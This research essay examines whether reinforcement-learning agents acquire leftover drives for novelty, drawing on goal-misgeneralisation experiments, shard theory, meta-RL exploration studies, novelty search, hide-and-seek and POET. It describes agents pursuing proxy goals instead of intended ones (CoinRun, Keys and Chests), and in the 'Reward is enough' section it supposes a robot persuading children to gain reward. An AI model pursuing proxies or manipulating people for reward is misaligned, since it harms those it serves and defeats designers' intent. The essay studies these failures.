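Something similar happens in trained networks with cues other than novelty. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places for the test, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

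Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that was only correlated with reward in training. An agent whose skills had failed would have fallen into pits or got stuck.

To find out what this agent was pursuing, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent that had learned to go to the wall should stop there or come back, but this one continued rightward through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. The agent's actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin in the same training run. The actor still responded somewhat to the coin, since it missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

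A maze experiment shows that the reward may not determine which goal an agent learns. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the learning algorithm.

The Keys and Chests experiment bears most closely on exploration. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, even though the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach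 the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that displayed its inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier target because they are a less sparse goal than chests.

Information resembles the keys in that it is a means to reward, an agent in a varied environment almost always needs more of it, and chances to gain it come more often than reward does. If agents keep collecting more keys than they can use, it is more plausible that agents would also keep collecting information beyond what they can use. But this support is only by analogy, because none of these experiments measured a preference for new things.

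In Keys and Chests, the researchers did not reward the agent for collecting keys. But Marklund and colleagues point out that reward functions often mix people's end goals with what they believe will help achieve them. If designers reward an agent for exploring because they expect exploration to help, a later drive for novelty is an expected result of that reward.

### When is a leftover a goal?

A two-in-three preference for the new option may be too weak to call a goal. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion, which compares how well a policy's path is explained by an agent pursuing some reward and by a device that responds to each situation in a fixed way. If the agent explanation makes the path more probable and the actual reward is low, the goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location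 was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had only memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this criterion never formally specifies what counts as low reward. This matters for novelty because a preference for new things may reduce reward very little. An agent that always picks the newer of two equally good options loses no reward, so it would not count as misgeneralising however strong its preference was. Showing misgeneralisation would require a test where choosing the new option lowers reward, such as the last pull of a lever.

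### How many counterexamples does it take?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere. In one of the mazes, the agent learned to head for the corner that had always held its cheese, and this habit was harder to correct. The agent kept using location as a guide until Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position over quite a large region around that corner.

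Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured this more systematically in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese usually lay in the top left corner; in another, it usually lay on a dish; the third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of training mazes in which the proxy and the real goal called for different behavior, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the proxy until that share reached about 10 percent in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in the dish maze.

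They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. Let α be the share of levels in which the proxy leads the agent astray, and scale the rewards so that no level gives more than 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing where the two goals agree and at most 1 where they don't, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training only gets within ε of that best average, and α is no larger than ε, then training might produce the proxy policy, though the theorem does not show that it will. By the same reasoning, a taste for novelty that ruins the result in one situation out of 200 lowers the average score by at most 0.005, and training that only gets within 0.005 of the best average may leave it in place.

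One remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. In work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the adversary searches for levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those mazes. The researchers proved that an ideal version of this method rules out goal misgeneralisation within the range of levels available.

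When 1 percent of levels were exceptions, all of their practical versions taught the agent the right goal in the corner maze. The strongest combination of methods, which altered existing levels and calculated the best possible return exactly, worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of exceptions they tried. But when the same level-altering method had to estimate the best possible return from what the agent had already achieved, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The agent rarely scored well in the mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

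More experience can also reduce misgeneralisation, even without more information about reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that still misgeneralised after training for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. An agent using an algorithm called ACE learned to go for the coin after further training in the altered levels, where it got no information about reward.

### Is reward what the agent wants?

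These experiments show that an agent can pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner makes the broader claim that agents trained with policy gradients will not, in general, come to care mainly about reward. He compares reward to a chisel that cuts habits of thought into the network.

His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise trash and pick it up. If the robot later works out that the button is what changes its weights, it has no particular reason to press it, because no earlier update strengthened a wish for button presses. Turner would call it a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose a press without tidying up over tidying up without a press. (He first wrote that reward reinforces the computations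 that came before it, then corrected this as untrue in general. His revised wording is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.)

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always goes along with reward. He also points to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

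Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, provided the agent explores enough to learn what every action leads to. Turner thinks no real agent will explore that much, since one that tried everything once would soon destroy itself. He compares this to addictive drugs, where someone who never takes a drug does not become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been.

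Turner and Quintin Pope built a theory of motivation on this idea. They describe human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a researcher. For instance, when a friend's smile triggers the brain's reward system, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. If this happens often enough, the person develops a lasting pull towards friendship in similar situations.

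On this view, a network could acquire a shard for novelty in the same way. The shard would respond to situations that resembled the rewarding ones and might be inactive elsewhere. The agent might open every unread file but show no interest in an unfamiliar lever. It would then fail the requirement that a drive for novelty persist across settings.

The main dispute is over which algorithms Turner's claim covers. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, cites Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some agents learn a model of their environment, including its rewards, and search it for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Such an agent acts for the sake of reward, and it should stop exploring once exploration yields no more useful information. Turner later added a note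 that his essay is about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't plan this way.

An agent that plans can still have leftover drives. It has to predict reward, and its predictions can depend on the wrong cue, just as the critic in CoinRun assigned value to the wall rather than the coin. A planner that had learned to predict reward wherever things are new would seek novelty very effectively until that prediction was corrected.

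Broad training could also favor agents that aim at reward itself. A cue such as "go right" may match reward in one game, but hardly any cue matches it across mazes, sonnets and software, so aiming at reward could become the only policy that always works. Turner accepts that broad training may strengthen thoughts about reward, but adds that it selects equally for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. He also leaves open the case of language models, which have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur and be strengthened from the start.

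Shard theory also lacks a definition precise enough for anyone to find and count shards in a network's weights, which makes the theory hard to refute. As an account of people, it must explain why twin studies find that many attitudes are partly heritable. Its defenders can reply that genes influence how people learn without specifying the attitudes themselves. But if Berlyne was right that play appears too early for association to explain it, human curiosity is a poor example of a learned shard. The CoinRun results support only the more modest claim that training an agent on a reward need not produce an agent that wants the thing rewarded.

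### Environments that favour novelty

A tendency to seek novelty is most likely to form where new things usually lead to reward and no better cue is available. In a foraging task where every patch of berries is empty after one visit, for example, unvisited patches are nearly always better than visited ones, and an agent that can't see berries from a distance has no other cue to follow.

The agent also has to be able to recognise what is new. Novelty depends on the agent's own history, unlike the colour of a gem or the right-hand side of a screen. A network without memory, such as those Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun, can't distinguish a room it has just left from one it has never entered unless the two look different. It could learn to approach closed lids or unlit corridors, but that would be a preference for those features rather than for novelty. To learn to respond to novelty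 itself, the network needs a memory, and new things must keep earning reward while looking different from one training task to the next. Agents that learn to explore across many tasks train under roughly these conditions, and environments that keep generating new tasks could supply the variety.

Designers can't remove the tilt toward novelty just by adding a better cue. In the coin example, the tilt survived alongside a perfect cue, because an agent that follows the coin makes very few mistakes and so gets very little correction. The tilt disappears when the agent regularly encounters new things that hold no reward. If the new option holds the reward half the time, w returns to 0, and if it does so less often, the agent comes to avoid novelty. Penalties for wasted steps and dangers among the unfamiliar options also weaken the tilt.

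Training must also include situations in which new information is useless, and these may be rare. In a game of fifty pulls, only the last pull is such a situation. With the odds of the two-lever example, an agent that tries the new lever first and keeps the better one earns about 32 over the game. Trying another untested lever on the final pull would reduce its total by an average of 0.2 if its usual lever gives 0.5, and by 0.7 if it gives 1. An agent that always did this would still earn about 98 or 99 percent of what it could have earned.

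## Does exploration emerge from reward alone?

An agent with a memory can learn to explore even if its designers reward only success at the task. Two groups showed this in 2016 using meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one agent across many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. Later work makes it less clear how much of the exploration comes from the reward, because designers often supply some exploration themselves and usually measure exploration only indirectly.

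### Learning how to learn

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used two nested loops to train a recurrent neural network, which has a memory because it carries an internal state from each step to the next. In the fast inner loop, the agent makes several attempts, or episodes, at one task, such as a maze with a fixed layout. At every step, the network receives its latest observation, its previous action, the reward that followed and whether the episode has ended. The memory carries over between episodes, and the researchers clear it only when they switch tasks. In the slow outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward across all episodes of a task.

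If the researchers cleared the memory after each episode, an agent that found the target on its first attempt would have to search for it again on the second. If they scored each episode separately, the update for the first attempt would not reflect a faster second one. When memory lasts across episodes and their rewards are summed, training can reinforce early exploration that leads to higher reward later.

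In the maze experiment, the agent earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 per step and another 0.001 each time it hit a wall. In small mazes it had not seen in training, its successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The weights stayed fixed during these tests, so the improvement came from memory. Occasionally the agent forgot where the target was and kept searching in the second episode, behavior that a memory lapse explains more simply than curiosity does.

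### Paying for information

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested whether such an agent would give up reward to gain information. They used a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among arms (levers) with unknown payouts. Nine of the eleven arms paid 1 and one paid 5, and the best arm's position changed from task to task. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1.0, and the amount revealed where the best arm was. For example, a payout of 0.2 meant that the second arm was the best.

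On the first pull, the informative arm yields 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for any other arm. But each task lasted five pulls, and the trained agent learned to pull the informative arm first and then the best arm four times, which yields an average of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. Trying the other ten arms one at a time until the best is found, then staying with it, yields an average of only 11.

Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems, can't find this strategy. It draws one guess about the payouts from its current beliefs, then plays whichever arm would be best if that guess were right. Since some other arm always pays 5, the informative arm isn't the best under any guess. The trained agent chose an arm it could know was poor for the sake of later pulls, which goes beyond trying arms that might pay well.

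However, Wang and colleagues supplemented this agent's task reward with a term in the training objective that favoured unpredictable choices, which they reduced to zero over the course of training. The finished agent explored deliberately, but its designers had encouraged some random exploration at the start.

### Can a greedy objective be enough?

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions under which an agent trained only to maximise task reward will explore. The environment must have recurring structure, so that information stays useful. The agent must remember earlier episodes. Training must also give actions credit for rewards that arrive in later episodes. Their claim is about learned exploration, and they open with the example of a child playing hide-and-seek who checks unfamiliar places because she wants to win rather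 than out of curiosity.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model with about three billion weights, using Q-learning. A Q-learning agent predicts how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. Training moves each prediction towards

r + γ max Q(next),

where r is the immediate reward, max Q(next) is the highest prediction at the following step, and γ determines how much later reward counts. Rentschler and Roberts used a separate γ for the boundary between episodes. At 0.9, an action gets credit for what the agent earns in later episodes, and at 0 it gets none.

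The agents faced two kinds of task, a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake. Each arm of the bandit gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Frozen Lake was a small grid with holes to avoid, and reaching the goal in t steps gave a reward of 1/t. After every episode, a new task replaced the current one with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average. In the scores below, 0 is the average for random play and 1 is the score of a player that knows the task in advance.

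| Condition | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks last 30 episodes on average, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Tasks last 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Tasks last 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Tasks last 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit across episodes | no appreciable drop | 0.408 |

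Rentschler and Roberts conclude that recurring structure and memory are both necessary for exploration to emerge. To their surprise, assigning credit across episodes was not necessary in the bandit task, though it helped in Frozen Lake.

### What the scores measure

Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly through total reward, reasoning that exploration helps agents find better strategies. This weakens the first two conclusions. When a bandit task lasts one episode, the agent pulls one arm without knowing anything about any of them. No strategy can beat random choice, so the score will be close to 0 whether or not the agent is still trying to explore. Thompson sampling uses the same exploration rule at every task length, yet its score fell from 0.614 with 30 episodes to 0.092 with three and −0.066 with one.

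The result for memory has a similar weakness. An agent that forgets what reward each arm gave will score badly even if it samples the arms carefully. These experiments show that an agent needs recurring structure and memory to benefit from exploring, but not that it stops exploring without them.

A high score is also weak evidence that an agent explores. Duan and colleagues tested a greedy player that always pulls the arm with the best record, treating an untried arm as if it had succeeded once and failed once. When an arm fails, the player leaves it because an untried one then looks better. With five arms and 100 pulls, this player averaged 74.8, compared with 49.9 for random play and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a near-optimal method. The greedy player achieved 88 percent of the Gittins index's advantage over random play without ever choosing an arm to learn about it.

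Rentschler and Roberts also recorded where the agent spent its time in one Frozen Lake grid, and they describe a progression from wide exploration to efficient paths. Yet in the first three episodes the agent spent 85 percent of its steps on the starting square or the one below it, compared with 73 percent from the eighth episode on. The clearer change was that it learned to avoid the holes. In some runs the agent never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, as expected of an agent that explores only for reward.

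### Pseudo-Thompson sampling

It is still unclear why the bandit agent that received no credit across episodes explored, since its objective gave it no reason to gather information. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that it approximated Thompson sampling. A network trained this way normally predicts the average reward for each arm, and an agent that always picks the highest average ignores uncertainty. But a transformer's predictions also vary with irrelevant details of its context. If they vary widely when the agent has little evidence and less as evidence accumulates, they could act like the random draws from an agent's beliefs that Thompson sampling uses. Little-known arms would then sometimes get the highest prediction, and the agent would try them.

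In support, they ran the same bandit several times with different random histories in the context. The agent's choices differed between runs at first and converged later. They call this mechanism "pseudo-Thompson sampling" and acknowledge that it has no theoretical proof.

A simpler possible explanation is greedy play. When all three arms look equally good, any irrelevant detail in the context can determine which one the agent picks, and once one arm has a clearly better record, the runs will agree on it. That would produce the same pattern without anything like a draw from beliefs. Rentschler and Roberts compared their agent with Thompson sampling and with a player that sometimes acts at random, but not with a purely greedy one, so their results can't distinguish greedy play from Thompson sampling. Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit would be a better test of information-seeking, because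 neither a greedy player nor a Thompson sampler has any reason to pull the informative arm.

### Where the first exploration comes from

Rentschler and Roberts' agent did not have to explore in order to learn. They generated its training data in advance by choosing actions uniformly at random, and Q-learning can learn from actions the agent did not choose. The data therefore already included the results of pulling every arm and moving in every direction. Before each test, they also filled the agent's context with a record of random play. If any of that record came from the task being tested, the agent had useful information before its first choice. Their objective contained no bonus for exploring, but much of the exploration came from these random actions rather than the agent's own choices.

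Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem that often makes agents fail when they must gather their own data. A robot cook doesn't benefit from finding the ingredients in a new kitchen until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it can find them. Early in training it can do neither, so if it happens to open the right cupboard, the meal still fails, and the update may make it less likely to open cupboards again.

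They illustrate this with a simple bandit in which one action reveals which other action will give a reward. If there are eight actions and the agent acts at random one time in ten, it will take the revealing action about once in 80 exploration episodes until it learns to favour it. From those few episodes, it must also learn how to use the information, and until it does, the revealing action looks no better than the others.

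Their remedy, an algorithm called DREAM, gives exploring and acting separate objectives. During training, the agent that acts receives a code identifying the current problem, so it can learn to cook before anyone has learned to search. A second objective penalises it for using more of the code than it needs, which strips out irrelevant facts such as the colour of the walls. The exploring agent then earns a reward at every step for recovering what remains:

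reward = log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before it) − c.

Here z is the useful part of the code, q is the probability a third network assigns to z given the exploration so far, and c is a small penalty per step. A step earns more reward if it makes z easier to infer. In new problems the code is unavailable, so the acting agent relies on what the explorer has found.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a grid where coloured buses led to different destinations in different problems. Three methods that learned everything from the final reward got the same return as an agent that did not explore. DREAM, whose explorer has its own reward, learned to ride all the useful buses and ignored grey ones that never helped. When the researchers removed the penalty on irrelevant information, the explorer wasted time on the grey buses too, because its reward now included the useless information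 they provided.

So task reward can fail to produce exploration even where exploring would earn more reward. Wang and colleagues' agent faced an easier version of the problem, since choosing randomly among eleven arms would often find the informative one, and the agent then needed only one pull to use what it had learned.

### Larger worlds and language models

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extends the 2016 approach to a large family of simulated 3D worlds. Its agent, DeepMind's AdA, keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts. The tasks can require experimentation, tool use or a division of labour with other players. AdA's training combined reinforcement learning with a large attention-based memory, a curriculum, and distillation, in which one network learns from another. According to *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), methods of this kind have adapted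 to new problems as fast as humans or faster, but they need thousands of different tasks, and a single AdA training run takes five weeks.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, to make up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection, which stays in its context along with the record of the attempt. Each action gets credit for the return of its own attempt, plus 0.6 times the return of the next attempt and 0.36 times that of the one after. If the first attempt fails and the second earns 1, the first attempt's actions get a credit of 0.6, whereas ordinary training would give them nothing. Succeeding immediately still earns more, so the model has no incentive to fail on purpose.

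Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of episodes, this method raised success rates by 11 percentage points in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop. The model also played more varied games of Minesweeper. Part of that variety was already present in the pretrained model, and the new method preserved more of it than ordinary training did. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the model has no hidden facts to uncover, and its gain must come from learning from failed plans or from better play in general.

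### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the much broader claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still needs to recognise nuts, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need similar abilities, and might learn to persuade children to make less mess. The paper's main artificial example is AlphaZero, which received a reward only at the end of each game and discovered new openings in Go.

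On this view, learning needs no separate objective. A person might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and no brain could hold in advance all the knowledge that every possible life would require, so an agent must learn in order to maximise reward. The same argument would apply to exploration.

The hypothesis is about what a *good* agent would do. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, perhaps with algorithms nobody has discovered yet. An agent stuck without exploring is not good in this sense, so the chicken-and-egg problem doesn't refute the hypothesis. But this definition also makes the hypothesis hard to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that it is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its proponents repeat the claim instead of offering specific evidence. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that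 maximising reward can't explain observed behaviour, and cites economists who reject self-interest as the standard of rational action.

Other critics question whether a reward can express everything that matters. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that a single number is sufficient, and points to methods that keep several objectives separate. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's present situation. Since novelty depends on the agent's history, such a reward could express it only if the situation included a record of past visits. That paper also leaves open whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

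Even if the hypothesis were true, it would help little with the question of drives. An agent that sacrificed reward for novelty would fall short of the maximum, so a perfect reward maximiser would learn to explore but could not have a drive for novelty that reduced its reward.

### When information stops paying

This prediction can be made precise for meta-reinforcement learning. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if training reaches its optimum, the network behaves like the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the most on average given the range of tasks and everything the agent has seen so far. With two pulls left in the eleven-armed bandit, that policy pulls the informative arm first, because this earns an average of 0.55 + 5 = 5.55, compared with 3.2 for guessing. With one pull left, it never pulls the informative arm, because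 that would earn 0.85 less on average than guessing and, as in the two-lever example, the information is worth nothing.

Real agents fall short of this optimum. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' agent averaged a total reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to imitate that method, so it could carry out a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning found. Part of such a gap might come from a leftover preference for information, which can remain when novelty and reward are imperfectly matched. Poor memory or plain error could also contribute, and we can't distinguish these causes from the score alone.

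Rentschler and Roberts' set-up would do little to correct a drive for information. When tasks last 30 episodes on average, the current task always has a 29 in 30 chance of continuing, so the agent can never know that a pull is its last. In training, an agent with this drive and one that explores only for reward would have the same reason to explore at every step.

### An experiment that could show more

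Wang and colleagues' bandit could be adapted to separate the two. Tasks would last between one and ten pulls, and the agent would see how many remained. A twelfth arm would give a random, uninformative reward between 0.1 and 1.0, with the same average of 0.55 as the informative arm. As with the familiar lever in the earlier test, only the final pulls that the informative arm receives beyond the twelfth arm's total would count as evidence of a drive.

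To rule out a preference for that particular arm, the researchers could reveal the position of the best arm before the first pull. Pulling the informative arm would then reveal nothing new, so an agent that seeks information should no longer favor it. They could also put the agent in a maze with a sign describing a room the agent can't enter, and see whether it takes a detour to read the sign.

Finally, researchers could train separate groups of agents with single-pull tasks making up 0, 1, 10 or 50 percent of their training tasks. If the preference for information disappeared when just 1 percent of tasks were that short, it would look like a habit. If it survived at 50 percent in agents that otherwise used the pull counter well, that would be much stronger evidence of a drive than any of the scores so far.

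## Does optimisation pressure produce open-ended exploration?

An agent that trains on levers or mazes explores until it finds what earns reward, and its objective then gives it no reason to look further. A child who has learned to walk goes on to climb, skip and balance on walls. For training to produce something similar, the pressure to score well would have to keep leading the system to develop new skills after it had mastered the first.

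### New, but still learnable

Researchers call this property open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it from the standpoint of an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another, such as aircraft designs, game strategies or successive versions of an agent. After seeing the first t products, the observer predicts product number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

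- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something less predictable always lies further ahead.
- **Learnability.** For every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past makes any given product easier to predict.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

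Taken literally, Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness is so weak that even a random walk can satisfy it. Suppose a walker on an endless street tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to step left or right. An observer who has watched for t minutes can best predict the walker's position at a later minute T by guessing that the walker will stay put, with an expected squared error of T − t. At minute 10, the expected error is 10 for minute 20 and 100 for minute 110, so positions further in the future are less predictable. Watching until minute 15 reduces the expected error for minute 20 to 5, so further observation improves the prediction. The walk is open-ended for this observer, but not for one who cares only about the direction of each step, which is always equally unpredictable. Hughes and colleagues accept that open-endedness depends on the observer. They let the choice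 of error measure determine what counts as interesting, and they give human observers priority.

Coin flips decide the walker's steps, so a system can be open-ended without containing anything that seeks novelty. Whether it stays open-ended also depends on its surroundings. If the street has a wall at each end, the error levels off, because the walker can't get further away than the length of the street. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition only up to some point in time. Their example is AdA, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

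### How a fixed goal can stop the search

A fixed objective ends exploration once the agent has met it. If every attempt earns the highest possible reward, the reward always equals the baseline and the policy-gradient updates vanish. Exploration can also end much earlier if small improvements lead to a point where every small change lowers the reward.

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) built two mazes with this kind of trap. Small neural networks steered a simulated robot, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT randomly changed these networks and let the highest-scoring ones reproduce. A network scored higher the closer its robot ended to the goal. In the harder maze, dead ends led close to the goal, while the real route first led through areas with much lower scores.

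In a second version, which they call novelty search, the score ignored the goal. It depended only on how far the robot ended from the places where others had ended:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where x is the robot's final position and the μᵢ are the k nearest final positions in the current population and an archive of earlier finds. A robot that stopped in a crowded dead end scored close to zero. In a third version, selection was random.

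| What selection rewarded | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ending near the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Ending somewhere new | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the harder maze, aiming for the goal was no better than selecting at random. Even in the easier one, it took an average of 56,334 trials, about three times as many as the 18,274 for novelty search. Two-legged walkers produced by novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for walkers selected for distance.

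These successes depended on choices that Lehman and Stanley made by hand. When they removed two of the outer walls from the harder maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for selection by nearness to the goal. In the closed maze, a robot could get somewhere new only by learning to steer round walls, but with the outer walls open it could just drive off into the empty space at a slightly different angle. The measure of novelty also mattered. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in quite different places could count as the same, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

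The robots themselves did not look for novelty either. The score compared each robot with others it never encountered. A robot that scored highly for reaching an empty corner would be expected to drive to the same corner if run again from the same start. Selecting for novelty produced a varied population of robots, each with fixed behaviour.

### An opponent that keeps improving

Competition can keep up the pressure without rewarding novelty, because each side's progress makes the other's task harder. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders earned 1 when all were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. During the first 40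 percent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything for hiding or seeking. Agents lost 10 for straying too far outside the play area and got no reward for exploring or touching objects.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
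| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues used PPO, so the update rule described earlier helps to explain the sequence. Once the hiders reliably sit inside a locked fort, the seekers almost always receive −1. The critic learns to predict this, and ordinary attempts hardly change the policy. But if a seeker happens to push a ramp against the fort and get over the wall, it receives 1 when the critic predicted −1, and training strengthens the actions that led there. As the seekers improve, the hiders' reward falls, and actions that get rid of ramps become more valuable to them.

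This process still depends on chance discoveries, and it can fail. Lehman and Stanley list known failures of such arms races in evolutionary computing. Both sides may settle into mediocre play or cycle through the same strategies, or one may get so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from losing. In hide-and-seek, fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the layout less between games, and sometimes the hiders learned only to run away and use boxes as movable shields.

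The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. The unplanned strategy of riding on boxes was possible only because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. Baker and colleagues describe the range of strategies in this world as inherently bounded and think agents would be unlikely to get past the sixth stage.

Transfer tests suggest that much of what the hide-and-seek agents learned was specific to the game. The agents were trained further on five new tasks. On three, they learned faster and ended with higher reward than either networks starting from scratch or agents trained to visit unfamiliar states. On a task that required building a shelter, they learned slightly more slowly than networks starting from scratch. These tests measured skill, so they don't show whether the agents would give up reward to handle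 an unfamiliar but useless object.

### Courses that change with the walkers

Instead of relying on an opponent, designers can have an algorithm generate new tasks. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this with a simulated two-legged walker and obstacle courses made of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. POET starts with a flat course and one untrained agent. It then repeats three operations:

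1. It makes random changes to courses whose agents are already doing well, and adds some of the new courses to the collection.
2. It trains each agent on its own course to walk forward efficiently without falling.
3. It tests agents on one another's courses and replaces an agent if another does better.

POET's training method estimates which way to move the weights by comparing many slightly altered copies of a network, so it is closer to gradient descent than Lehman and Stanley's method. Used without the rest of POET, it got stuck in a similar way. Wang, Lehman and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on each, five times per course. Solving a course required a score of 230, but the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to walk up to a dangerous obstacle and stand still, because falling carried a 100-point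 penalty.

POET got past such obstacles partly by moving agents between courses. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When the researchers turned transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

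POET rewarded its agents only for walking. The agents did not choose their courses, and new ones came from rules that the designers had written. POET accepted a new course only if its agent initially scored between 50 and 300 on it, which excluded courses that were too hard or too easy. Of the courses that passed, it favoured those least like any earlier course.

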